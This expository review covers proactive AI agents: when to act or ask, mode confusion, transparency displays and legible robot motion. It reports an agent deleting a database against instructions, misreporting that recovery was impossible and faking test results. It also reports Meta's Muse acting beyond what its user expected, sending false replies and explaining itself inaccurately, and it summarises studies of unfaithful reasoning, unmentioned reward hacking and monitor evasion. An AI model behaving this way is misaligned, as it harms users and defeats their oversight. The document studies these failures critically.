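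Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. But they had fixed this penalty and the value of a right answer in advance, so the result shows that language models can use such numbers but doesn't show whether they can work them out themselves.

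### Choosing the moment

An offer of help can be correct but come too early. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that the delay rose with message length in a rough S-shape. It was short for brief messages, grew with longer ones, and levelled off after a certain length. In the sample he shows from one user, every delay was under ten seconds. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could also fit a curve to its own user's habits. After asking a question, it waited longer for a reply when it estimated that a yes was more likely, then apologised and disappeared if none came.

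People also pause when they are stuck, which suggests inactivity as a simpler trigger for help. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared help on request with help after inactivity. Its 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red one out. A third got no help, and another third could press a button to have a computer make as many moves as they chose. The rest decided before each puzzle how many seconds of inactivity would trigger the computer's help and how many moves it would make. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which shrank by a cent a second and by five cents for every move the computer made. The helper was a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, so the two kinds of help differed only in how they started.

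Pauses carried information, since people typically paused longer before pressing the button than between about 92% of their other moves. They waited 4.7 seconds on average before pressing it, whereas the timer brought help after 7.3 seconds. All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles, and the group without help kept more of its money than the timer group.

The timer group rated the computer more helpful than the button group did, at 5.0 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was statistically significant only when Luo and colleagues adjusted for either how much help people had used or how far they had got. Four of their fifteen adjusted comparisons of this kind were significant, all on two closely related scales. This is weak evidence that people like a timer better. It also concerns a very mild form of initiative, because the participants had set the timers themselves.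 *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), classes this sort of timer as automation because the system has nothing left to decide.

### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly, which, as Horvitz points out, implicitly chooses utilities. Either way, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes prompts that test whether a model notices when one of these values is missing. In its example, an event has a 30% chance of happening, a false alarm carries a loss of 20 and a miss carries a loss of 80. The expected loss is 14 for acting and 24 for holding back, so it is better to act even though the event will probably not happen. If a user tells her assistant only that she hates missing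 meetings, it still needs to know how much she minds false alarms.

Half of LookOut's initial training messages concerned scheduling, a larger share than in most inboxes. A classifier trained on that mixture will overestimate the probability that a message in an ordinary inbox concerns scheduling, unless someone corrects for the difference. If only one message in ten calls for the calendar, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31. With the utilities in the table, LookOut would then act on a message that barely justified asking the user. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction, although LookOut's continued learning from its owner's mail should have reduced the error.

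Agents that turn medical questions into database queries face a similar choice between giving a doubtful answer and withholding it. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) sets a threshold by the same reasoning. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This rule is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, so the method first adjusts them so that, for example, answers rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time.

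Designers who lack these numbers can ask a language model to estimate them. Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, did this with Gumbo, an assistant that watches a user's screen and offers suggestions. For each suggestion, a model estimated the chance that the user would value it, the benefit if they did, and the harm of interrupting for nothing or missing a chance to help. Gumbo then applied the rule devised by Horvitz, one of the paper's co-authors. It still made too many suggestions at times, because the rule judges each one separately and ignores how many others the user has just seen. The researchers had to add a limit of one a minute.

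They also compared the model's confidence in its statements about users with how often the users agreed. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. In a test on 18 people's email, 76% of the statements were correct and the score was 0.17. Always giving a probability of 76% would have scored 0.18. In a later trial, in which five people used Gumbo for five days, the score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50%. Shaikh and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated and note that most of its errors came from too little confidence, which is the safer direction. The score from the later trial doesn't support their description of the model as well calibrated. Both scores also cover only statements about the user, and Horvitz's rule depends just as heavily on the costs and benefits.

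*Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) raises a deeper objection. It argues that methods of this kind assume the right goal is already among the candidates. If the right goal is missing, a system can be very confident and still misunderstand the task, and better calibration would not fix this. LookOut, for example, considered only whether the user wanted her calendar. It could correctly conclude that she didn't, but it had no way to represent that she wanted to get out of the meeting.

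### Actions that cannot be undone

If the system opens the wrong week of a calendar, the user can fix the mistake with a click. Suppose instead that the action deletes her email, and that a wrong deletion has a utility of −10. (The scale from 0 to 1 is only a convention, and rescaling or shifting all the utilities together doesn't change the thresholds.) With everything else as in the table, the system still starts asking at a probability of 0.31, but it acts without asking only above 0.986. If a wrong deletion has a utility of −100, that second threshold rises to 0.9985.

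The method asks about nearly every deletion, which is reassuring, but its decision depends on telling 98% from 99%. If the estimate is slightly too high, the system deletes without asking. The calibration figures for Gumbo give no reason to trust a model's probabilities to that precision.

Horvitz's equations also treat waiting as final, although a system that waits can usually act later, when it knows more. Tang and colleagues include this option in the value of waiting. An irreversible action removes the option, so a calculation that leaves out its value will favour irreversible actions too much, unless delay itself does serious harm.

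Their main remedy is to take some decisions out of the calculation. An agent may choose only among actions that the person has permitted and whose chance of causing severe harm is below a fixed limit. No expected benefit, however large, justifies an exception. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask, but signs that the person would probably agree don't count as consent. Under this rule, Summer Yue's agent would not have been allowed to delete her old email, however sure it was that she wanted it gone, because she had told it not to act until she said so. Gumbo's designers set a similar limit. It could search for a shop that rents suits, but it was not supposed to order a suit.

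When the user can easily correct an action, by contrast, acting is a way of asking, because her correction tells the agent what she wanted. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include the value of such corrections when they compare acting with asking. When users could easily correct an answer, their method often calculated that a question would add nothing. On household tasks where users could not make such corrections, the method satisfied 56–59% of their preferences. A model trained specially for the job satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, so the burden of answering a question was again an assumption. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, and did not adapt their questions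 to the situation.

### When the person is acting too

All these calculations treat the person mainly as a source of evidence about what she wants. In shared work she also changes the situation, which affects the utilities as well as the probability.

Suppose the user has read the message and is already opening her calendar. She almost certainly wants to schedule something, so p is close to 1. But she hardly needs help any more, so the utility of waiting when she has the goal, u(¬A,G), might rise from 0.4 to 0.9. The threshold for acting then rises to 0.89, and asking is never the best option. If the assistant's draft would cover hers and get in the way, u(A,G) may drop below u(¬A,G), and acting is then not justified at any value of p. Horvitz's equations handle this correctly if someone updates the utilities. A system that uses her behaviour only to estimate p will step in when she hardly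 needs help.

Shaikh and colleagues report a similar problem with Gumbo, whose poorer suggestions often concerned tasks the user was finishing or had already finished. Later methods haven't dealt with the problem either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the user and the agent take turns, and that only the agent takes physical actions in household tasks. They leave the case in which both can act to future work.

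The person's reactions also give the system biased feedback. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent finds out whether its help was welcome only when it offers some. When it stays silent, it cannot tell whether it missed a chance to help. If it learns only from accepted offers, it will come to favour moments when people readily accept help, which may not be when they most need it. LookOut partly avoided this problem because users could call it themselves, and each call revealed an opportunity it had missed. But a user who has learned to wait for the assistant stops making those calls, so the assistant no longer finds out what it missed.

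One of LookOut's features made the decision to act depend less on guesswork. In manual mode, LookOut never acted on its own, but it could show a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have done so. The user could point at the icon to see the action LookOut would have taken. She could then decide whether to accept it based on what she was about to do, which was information the system lacked.

### How language-model agents choose now

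In a group conversation, waiting means staying silent while others talk. A language model normally replies to any conversation it receives, so designers have to add the option of staying silent. In *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model first looks for a breakdown in the group's work, such as a forgotten budget limit or an argument that keeps repeating itself. If it finds nothing worth interrupting for, it stays silent. Otherwise, it follows instructions written for that kind of breakdown and writes a short message to the group.

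The test of ProACT used 3,244 points in conversations. Most came from meetings and public discussions of software problems, and 800 were synthetic. Half of the points were labeled for silence and half for a message. Without ProACT, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replied at every point labeled for silence. With ProACT, it replied at 39% of those points and stayed silent at about 28% of the points labeled for a message. Another language model, acting as judge, accepted most of these silences because people were already sorting out the problem.

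The comparison favors ProACT. The researchers asked the plain model only for its next message. A fairer comparison would have added a sentence telling that model it could stay silent. The judge was also lenient, accepting about 65% of the plain model's replies at points labeled as needing none. In a real meeting, far fewer than half of all turns need an outsider's comment. If one turn in twenty did, an agent that spoke up at 39% of the other turns would interrupt about 37 times in a hundred turns and make at most five useful contributions.

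An agent's choice between acting and staying silent is harder when it has a week's worth of work it could do. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built Proactivity-Gym to test this. It contains ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days, with a clock, working tools and a simulated user. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do. In one scenario, the agent works out that a user who asked about the price of a monitor also needs a cable, which brings the total cost to £160. The right product is the same for all three users, but the most cautious wants to approve even a saved shopping plan, another allows the plan but not the purchase, and the third lets the agent buy both items straight away.

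Oh and colleagues tested nine models in three kinds of agent software, 23 combinations in all, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. They scored the agents separately on the quality of their work, on scheduling (whether they did urgent tasks first and put off competing ones), and on how often they went exactly as far as the user wanted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65.1 out of 100 for its work, 51.7% for scheduling and 52.4% for going exactly as far as the user wanted. Every other model scored below 20% for scheduling and between 39% and 51% on the last measure.

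The scores for good work were only weakly related to the other two, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for good work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its measures of trust levelled off. A model that does better work is therefore not necessarily better at deciding how much to do on its own. Stronger models have come out since, and the test would be worth repeating on them.

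The same researchers then asked 30 people, all familiar with such agents, to judge 14 written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work only 26.7% of the time. They accepted help prepared while they were away 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correction in the morning. Timing was not the only difference between these cases, because the first kind of help also took resources that the user needed. In a cleaner comparison, where immediate help took ten minutes to review and conflicted with nothing, 64.4% still preferred to have it prepared while they were away. LookOut applied the same idea on a smaller scale, with a delay of a few seconds.

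Four of the scenarios followed an agent through a week. In one, a language student tells the agent to always get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. On the second day it proposes a session and waits for her answer. On the fourth day it adds a session without asking, at a free time and with the right material, and then tells her. Across these scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent first respected the user's wishes and then ignored them. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent first ignored the user's wishes and then respected them. When an agent lapsed once and then returned to good behaviour, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. The participants were reading about somebody else's agent, so these figures may not match what people would feel about their own.

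Although the agent guessed the goal correctly on the fourth day, and acting on a correct guess is normally the best outcome in Horvitz's terms, asking would have been better for someone who had asked to confirm everything first. She gets more utility from a question than from an unannounced action whether or not she wants the session, so asking is better than acting at every probability that she wants it, including certainty.

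## How a system tells people what it is doing and what it will do next

An agent that chooses sensibly between acting and asking can still surprise its user if the user is wrong about the rules it is following. Airline pilots had this problem decades before people used AI agents. In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft with a flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and can fly it through the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Each of the system's modes is a different set of rules for what the aircraft holds steady and what it lets vary. In one mode, the aircraft descends along a path stored in the computer, while in another it descends at the rate the pilot has set, regardless of the stored path. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which settings or rules an automated system is following. A pilot with mode confusion may do everything correctly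 for one mode while the aircraft is in another.

### What the pilots missed

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together their studies of how pilots used these systems. They first asked airline pilots to describe occasions when the system had given them trouble, and watched others train on a newly computerised aircraft. The pilots learned the standard operations well enough. But even experienced pilots lost track of what the system was doing in some situations and had gaps in their knowledge of how it worked.

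The researchers then used these reports to design a simulated flight, which 20 airline pilots flew. They placed events along the route that would reveal whether each pilot knew what the system was doing and what it would do next. In one event the pilot had to abandon a take-off at about 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle still drives the levers toward take-off power, so if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the throttle, they move forward again when he lets go. Many of the pilots left it connected. They could make the system work in ordinary conditions, so problems like this one stayed hidden until something unusual happened and there was little time to think.

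Pilots choose some mode changes, and the system makes others by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. The title of one paper in the NASA report is a question this provokes: "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced pilots during a one-hour flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, where a few letters on the instrument panel showed the system's current mode. The pilots watched speed, altitude and heading much more than the mode display. They often failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. Sometimes they read the letters but did not work out what they meant for the aircraft's behaviour. According to a survey of pilots at a US airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), distraction makes this worse, as when pilots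 fail to notice the mode after reprogramming the computer or dealing with another interruption.

In a later simulation on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time, pilots still made mode errors. The study also found that the A320 created more opportunities than earlier aircraft for pilots to intervene too late or not at all, because its automation did more without instructions.

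### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 an AI agent caused the same kind of confusion in a much smaller matter. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, was selling a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, deal with buyers. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes his screenshots, which show an asking price of CA$15 and a buyer who planned to come between 8 and 10 that night. Muse had accepted an offer and given out the address of Robb's building without his knowledge, and Robb was out. The buyer arrived at about 9:15. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account that read "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before it told Robb what had happened.

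Robb first said that he had never approved the arrangement. He then went through the records with Meta and found that he had allowed more than he realised. During setup, Muse had asked for permission to send Marketplace messages once or always, and he had chosen "Allow Always". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls".

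These accounts are compatible. Robb doesn't deny that he chose the setting, but he told the Associated Press that he had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or shared his address (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Sellers on Marketplace accept offers and arrange pickups by sending messages, so permission to send any message was also permission to make a deal. Meta's controls worked as designed, and Robb was wrong about which rule was in force.

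His mistake was reasonable, because few people would guess that Muse handles selling differently from buying. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), promised that Muse would check with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. If Robb had been buying the keyboard, Muse would have had to ask him at the checkout. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reported that when Muse launched there two months later, it still required separate approval for each purchase, even from a shop the user had already connected.

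Meta offered standing permissions because its executives were concerned that people who have to approve every small action will start approving without thinking, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports. Part of the trouble was also an error, acknowledged by Meta, in which Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less for another item than the minimum he had set.

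According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. This should help people when they choose the setting, but the pilots had been trained on their modes and still lost track of them in flight. A setting is easiest to forget when it takes effect long after someone chose it. It would probably help more if Muse also sent a short notice when it accepted an offer, stating the price, the pickup time and the permission it was relying on. With that notice, Robb could have cancelled before the buyer left home.

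The buyer had been misled too, since he couldn't tell which messages came from software. Robb suggested labelling them "Sent By Muse".

### What a display should contain

Jessie Chen and colleagues (2014), at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a general model of what a system should show, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. It adapts an older account in which people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen. The model has a level of information for each of these. The right-hand column below shows invented messages for each level in the keyboard sale.

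| Level | Information about the agent | What Muse could have told Robb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its goals, status and actions | I am selling your keyboard. I have accepted an offer and am sending the buyer your pickup address. |
| 2 | Its reasoning | He can collect it tonight, and you have always allowed Marketplace replies. |
| 3 | Its projections and uncertainty | He should arrive between 8 and 10. I don't know whether you will be at home. |

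Robb would have learned from the message about actions that a deal existed, and the message about reasoning would have reminded him of the permission. Only the last message would have shown him that the plan depended on something Muse didn't know. A list of completed actions is the easiest display to build, but it leaves out this kind of information.

Chen and colleagues later extended the model to cover what the agent needs to know about the person's goals, reasoning and expectations. Most of the experiments test only what the agent shows the person.

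### Experiments on transparency

In the best-known test of the model, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to play the operator of a group of unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. In each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. The recommended plan was wrong in three missions out of eight because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Participants had this information and had to choose between the plans.

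Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest gave basic information about the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also gave projected outcomes and uncertainty. The researchers counted correct use (taking the recommended plan when it was right) and correct rejection (choosing the other plan when the recommendation was wrong). Both counts are necessary because someone who accepted every recommendation would have chosen correctly in five of every eight missions without catching any errors.

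Performance, trust in the agent and usability ratings all improved as the display gave more information. Participants did not take longer to decide, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a heavier workload. This was encouraging because earlier studies had found that transparency improved decisions but required extra time and effort. However, the fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agent also made a kind of mistake that explanations make easier to spot. If an agent shows that it chose a plan for speed, an operator who knows that the commander wants stealth can see what is wrong.

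Wright and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, found that adding more information could undo the benefit of giving people an agent's reasons. Their participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from command. An agent called RoboLeader suggested changes to the route and was right 66% of the time. One group received only the suggestions, another also received reasons, and a third received the reasons plus the age of the reports behind them. Participants who received the reasons alone made better decisions and accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who received none. Participants who also received the age of the reports made worse decisions and accepted more bad suggestions than those who received the reasons alone. A report's age affects whether people should believe it, but a busy person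 still has to work out how much to discount an old report.

Loft and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to Mercado's and got a less favourable result. People chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from an imperfect adviser. They could check its advice with a calculator, which incurred a small penalty. Those who saw a more transparent adviser were no more accurate, but they checked less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count the saved effort as a benefit, which it is as long as accuracy holds up. The result is also a concern because the display led people to check less without helping them reject more bad advice.

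One possible explanation for these results is that the effect of transparency depends on whether the display gives people a way to catch the system's errors. In Mercado's experiment, participants could compare the agent's reasons with facts the agent had not considered. A display that doesn't allow this comparison may just make the advice look well founded. This explanation remains untested because the experiments also differed in how busy people were and in what each display contained.

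Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments from safety-critical work. They cautiously concluded that when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, transparency tends to improve their awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload. Most of this research used specially designed displays and trained participants, but ordinary users of agents rarely have such displays or training.

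Findings on newer agents are more mixed. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers published since 2019 and recommends making an agent's intentions visible, with explanations suited to the task and the user's expertise. One study it cites found that explaining an agent's behaviour improved people's performance, most of all with complex systems. Another found that a structured account of an agent's plan helped people understand it, and a third argued that an agent should model what its listener believes before explaining anything. But in a fourth, implicit communication improved task results while people understood less of what the agent was doing. A study that measures only performance or only understanding may therefore miss a decline in the other.

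Zhu and colleagues searched only the ACM Digital Library, which does not include *Human Factors*, the journal that published Mercado's and Loft's experiments. Their review is therefore separate evidence and doesn't settle the disagreement between those two studies.

### Plans and progress in present agents

Many of the agents that programmers now use show their work as a running stream of text. Suppose a programmer types a request to fix a bug in the login page. The agent reports which file it is reading and what it has found, shows the exact lines it wants to add or remove, and asks whether to apply them. It then runs the tests and reports the result. De Masi (2026) argues in *Terminal Is All You Need* that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of the code editor Cursor have all come to use this pattern because a single stream can serve as conversation, explanation,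 record and request for approval.

For longer jobs, the agent can list its steps before it starts. In one of De Masi's examples, a user asks for checks on what people type into a form. The agent plans to check email format and password strength, and to update the tests. The user drops the password check and asks for unique usernames instead, and the agent revises its plan before writing any code. The user can correct the plan in a sentence, which could be much faster than correcting the finished code.

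De Masi bases his case for text on design theory and on what has become popular, not on an experiment. He proposes an experiment in which people would supervise the same task through a readable text stream and through a replay of an agent clicking around a graphical interface. It would measure whether they trusted the agent the right amount and intervened at the right moments. Popularity among programmers is weak evidence that text works for other people, because programmers can read the commands and the changed lines of code.

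Some studies have tested visible plans directly. Feng and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, a document editor in which a researcher and an agent write a plan together and divide up its steps. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, the agent was easier to steer through Cocoa than through a chat interface, and no harder to use. The study was small, and the participants were experts working on their own subjects, so they were well placed to notice a bad step.

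*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. This approach worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary during execution. But people easily put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible. A missing step is hard to spot in an orderly list, particularly for someone who delegated the task because they don't know how to do it. Whether people reject bad plans when an agent asks for their approval is a separate question.

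The text stream also has a weakness that De Masi doesn't discuss. It mixes direct records of events, such as a command and its output, with sentences the language model wrote about those events, and the two can look almost the same on the screen. The line "all 14 tests passed" is good evidence that the tests passed if it comes from the testing program, but if the model wrote it, somebody still has to check it.

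### When the report is false

In the transparency experiments, the researchers wrote what the agent displayed about its reasons, so the display was accurate even when the agent recommended the wrong plan. A language model writes its own status reports, which can be as wrong as anything else it writes.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran commands that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

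The agent's error about recovery could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding the database from scratch. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. It may not have had information about what Replit could restore, but it stated its guess as a fact, and Lemkin could not tell from the wording that nothing had been tested. Lemkin also reported that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and false test results. An agent can therefore be wrong about the current state of the work as well as about its options.

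Muse has made similar mistakes without being asked anything. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. According to one post, Muse interrupted a chat about the weather for fishing with the balances of two bank accounts. Reuters couldn't establish whether such messages exposed real data or were invented. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that the likely cause was built-in prompts that push the agent to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to make up messages in response.

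This finding is awkward for anyone who wants agents to keep their partners informed. In the theory of joint commitment, a party speaks because it has learned something its partner needs to know. An agent that must send messages on a schedule may have nothing to report, but a language model can still produce a message. A designer who wants more updates should therefore tie them to events that another program can confirm, such as a completed payment or a changed file.

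### Asking an agent why it did something

When an agent surprises people, they naturally ask it to explain itself. The columnist Jason Aten did so when Muse appeared to know the contents of private messages on his Mac, and it answered that it was syncing his notifications. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Meta's Singleton called Muse's explanation inaccurate. He said Muse could not read messages unless the user had switched on both a connector and a Mac setting called Full Disk Access.

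In *Muse privacy and trust*, the developer Manton Reece (2026) describes testing part of Meta's claim. He wrote code that tried to open the database where the Mac stores messages, but the operating system blocked it. When he tried to reach the database through another program, a warning appeared that Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission, but that it is very hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

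Later tests support his caution. Constantin reports that Reuters, working with staff from the messaging app Signal and the AI Now Institute, got Muse to read Signal messages on a Mac through its accessibility and screenshot tools. On an Android phone, Muse read them through its access to notifications. The tests show that blocking access to a database doesn't block every way of reading a message, but they involved a different app and don't prove what happened on Aten's computer.

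Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the steps they traced inside the model. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

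Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, even though a person might expect it to be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. A reader would usually have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no mention of the hint.

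The researchers also trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded a certain wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning is still useful. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, studied harder tasks in which a model had to write out intermediate steps to succeed. Models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. So the reasoning an agent writes during a long job may reveal a good deal about the job, even if it omits a simple influence on one of the agent's choices. An agent's answer to "why did you do that?", such as the confession of the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, is weaker evidence. These experiments used models from 2025, and the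 percentages may be quite different for current ones.

### What a person can check instead

The most useful records are those the agent doesn't write itself. A programmer can use version control, which stores earlier versions of files, to see which lines have changed, and can run the tests herself. Someone whose agent handles email can check the sent and deleted folders. Lemkin found out whether recovery was possible by trying the rollback, which was better evidence than anything more the agent could have told him.

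Logs serve the same purpose when a separate program keeps them. An agent that can run any command on a computer may be able to edit a log stored there, by accident or otherwise. Meta promises Muse's users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Meta also runs a separate agent, Sentinel, which has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, so Sentinel would be well placed to keep an independent record.

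In Robb's case, the records showed what had happened and which permission Muse had relied on. Neither his memory nor the agent's apology could have established this. The main limitation of such records is that someone has to read them in time to act, and Robb read them after the buyer had gone home. Even a list of planned actions could have warned him in time only if he had checked it that evening, and he had handed over the sale to avoid having to do that.

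Records are also better at showing what an agent has changed than what it has read. Deleting an email leaves a gap and sending a message leaves a copy, but reading a message may leave no trace unless the operating system or the app records it. This is why Aten and Meta could argue about what Muse had seen, and neither could prove its account. The Los Angeles Times reported that in October 2026 Apple announced new controls on the Mac for agents that access mail, messages and browsing history, because users might be allowing this without fully understanding it.

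## How behaviour and explanations are fitted to what people expect

Logs help only if somebody reads them in time, and Robb did not. People who work side by side rely less on records because they can watch each other. When a colleague reaches for the salt, the others can see what he wants without being told. Roboticists have worked out how a robot can plan its movements so that people can tell its goal from them. Researchers in automated planning have studied the related problem of behaviour that looks wrong to a person who is missing some fact. In both cases the agent plans using an estimate of what its observer believes.

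### Predictable motion and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement. In handwriting, for example, people's scrawl in their diaries is predictable to anyone who knows them, but they write a note more carefully if someone else has to read it.

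A longer account of the work, by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function C gives each path ξ a number, such as its length, and the most predictable path is the cheapest one. The score falls exponentially as the cost rises:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

To score legibility, the robot needs a model of somebody guessing its goal. Suppose its hand started at S and has now reached Q. The modelled observer considers each possible goal G and asks how sensible the path so far would be as a way of getting there:

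P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved, V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from Q to G, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the lowest-cost path to G that begins with the observed path against the lowest-cost path to G overall. A goal becomes less likely as the observed path becomes more of a detour on the way to it.

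Legibility is the average probability that this observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, because almost any path makes the goal obvious by the end. One choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025).

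### Reaching for one of two objects

The following numbers are invented. Two cups stand 30 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 5 cm left of centre and the other 5 cm right. The robot's target is the right-hand cup. Each path has a penalty equal to its length in centimetres, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the target.

If the hand goes straight to the cup, a quarter of the way there it has moved 7.5 cm forward and 1.25 cm to the right. The path so far is the same whichever cup is the target, and both cups were equally far from the start, so the probabilities depend only on the remaining distances. The hand is now 0.54 cm closer to the right-hand cup than to the other, which gives the correct cup a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.54)), or about 63%.

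Now suppose the hand moves 5 cm to the right over the same 7.5 cm of forward travel, and then straight ahead. At the bend it is 2.12 cm closer to the right-hand cup than to the other, and the probability that it is reaching for the right-hand cup is 89%. This path is 1.1 cm longer than the straight one and about a third as predictable by the first formula, but the observer can tell much sooner which cup to leave alone.

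Animators use the same technique and call it exaggeration. Dragan and Srinivasa's software started from the straight path and adjusted it repeatedly to raise the legibility score, which produced the bend without their having programmed it in. Exaggeration doesn't always make a movement more legible, though. If three cups stand in a row, the most legible way to reach the middle one is to go straight to it, since a bend in either direction would suggest one of its neighbours.

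### Tests with people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching towards one of two objects. Some participants imagined the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the path with the better predictability score as the closer match for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effects were small, with the choice of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

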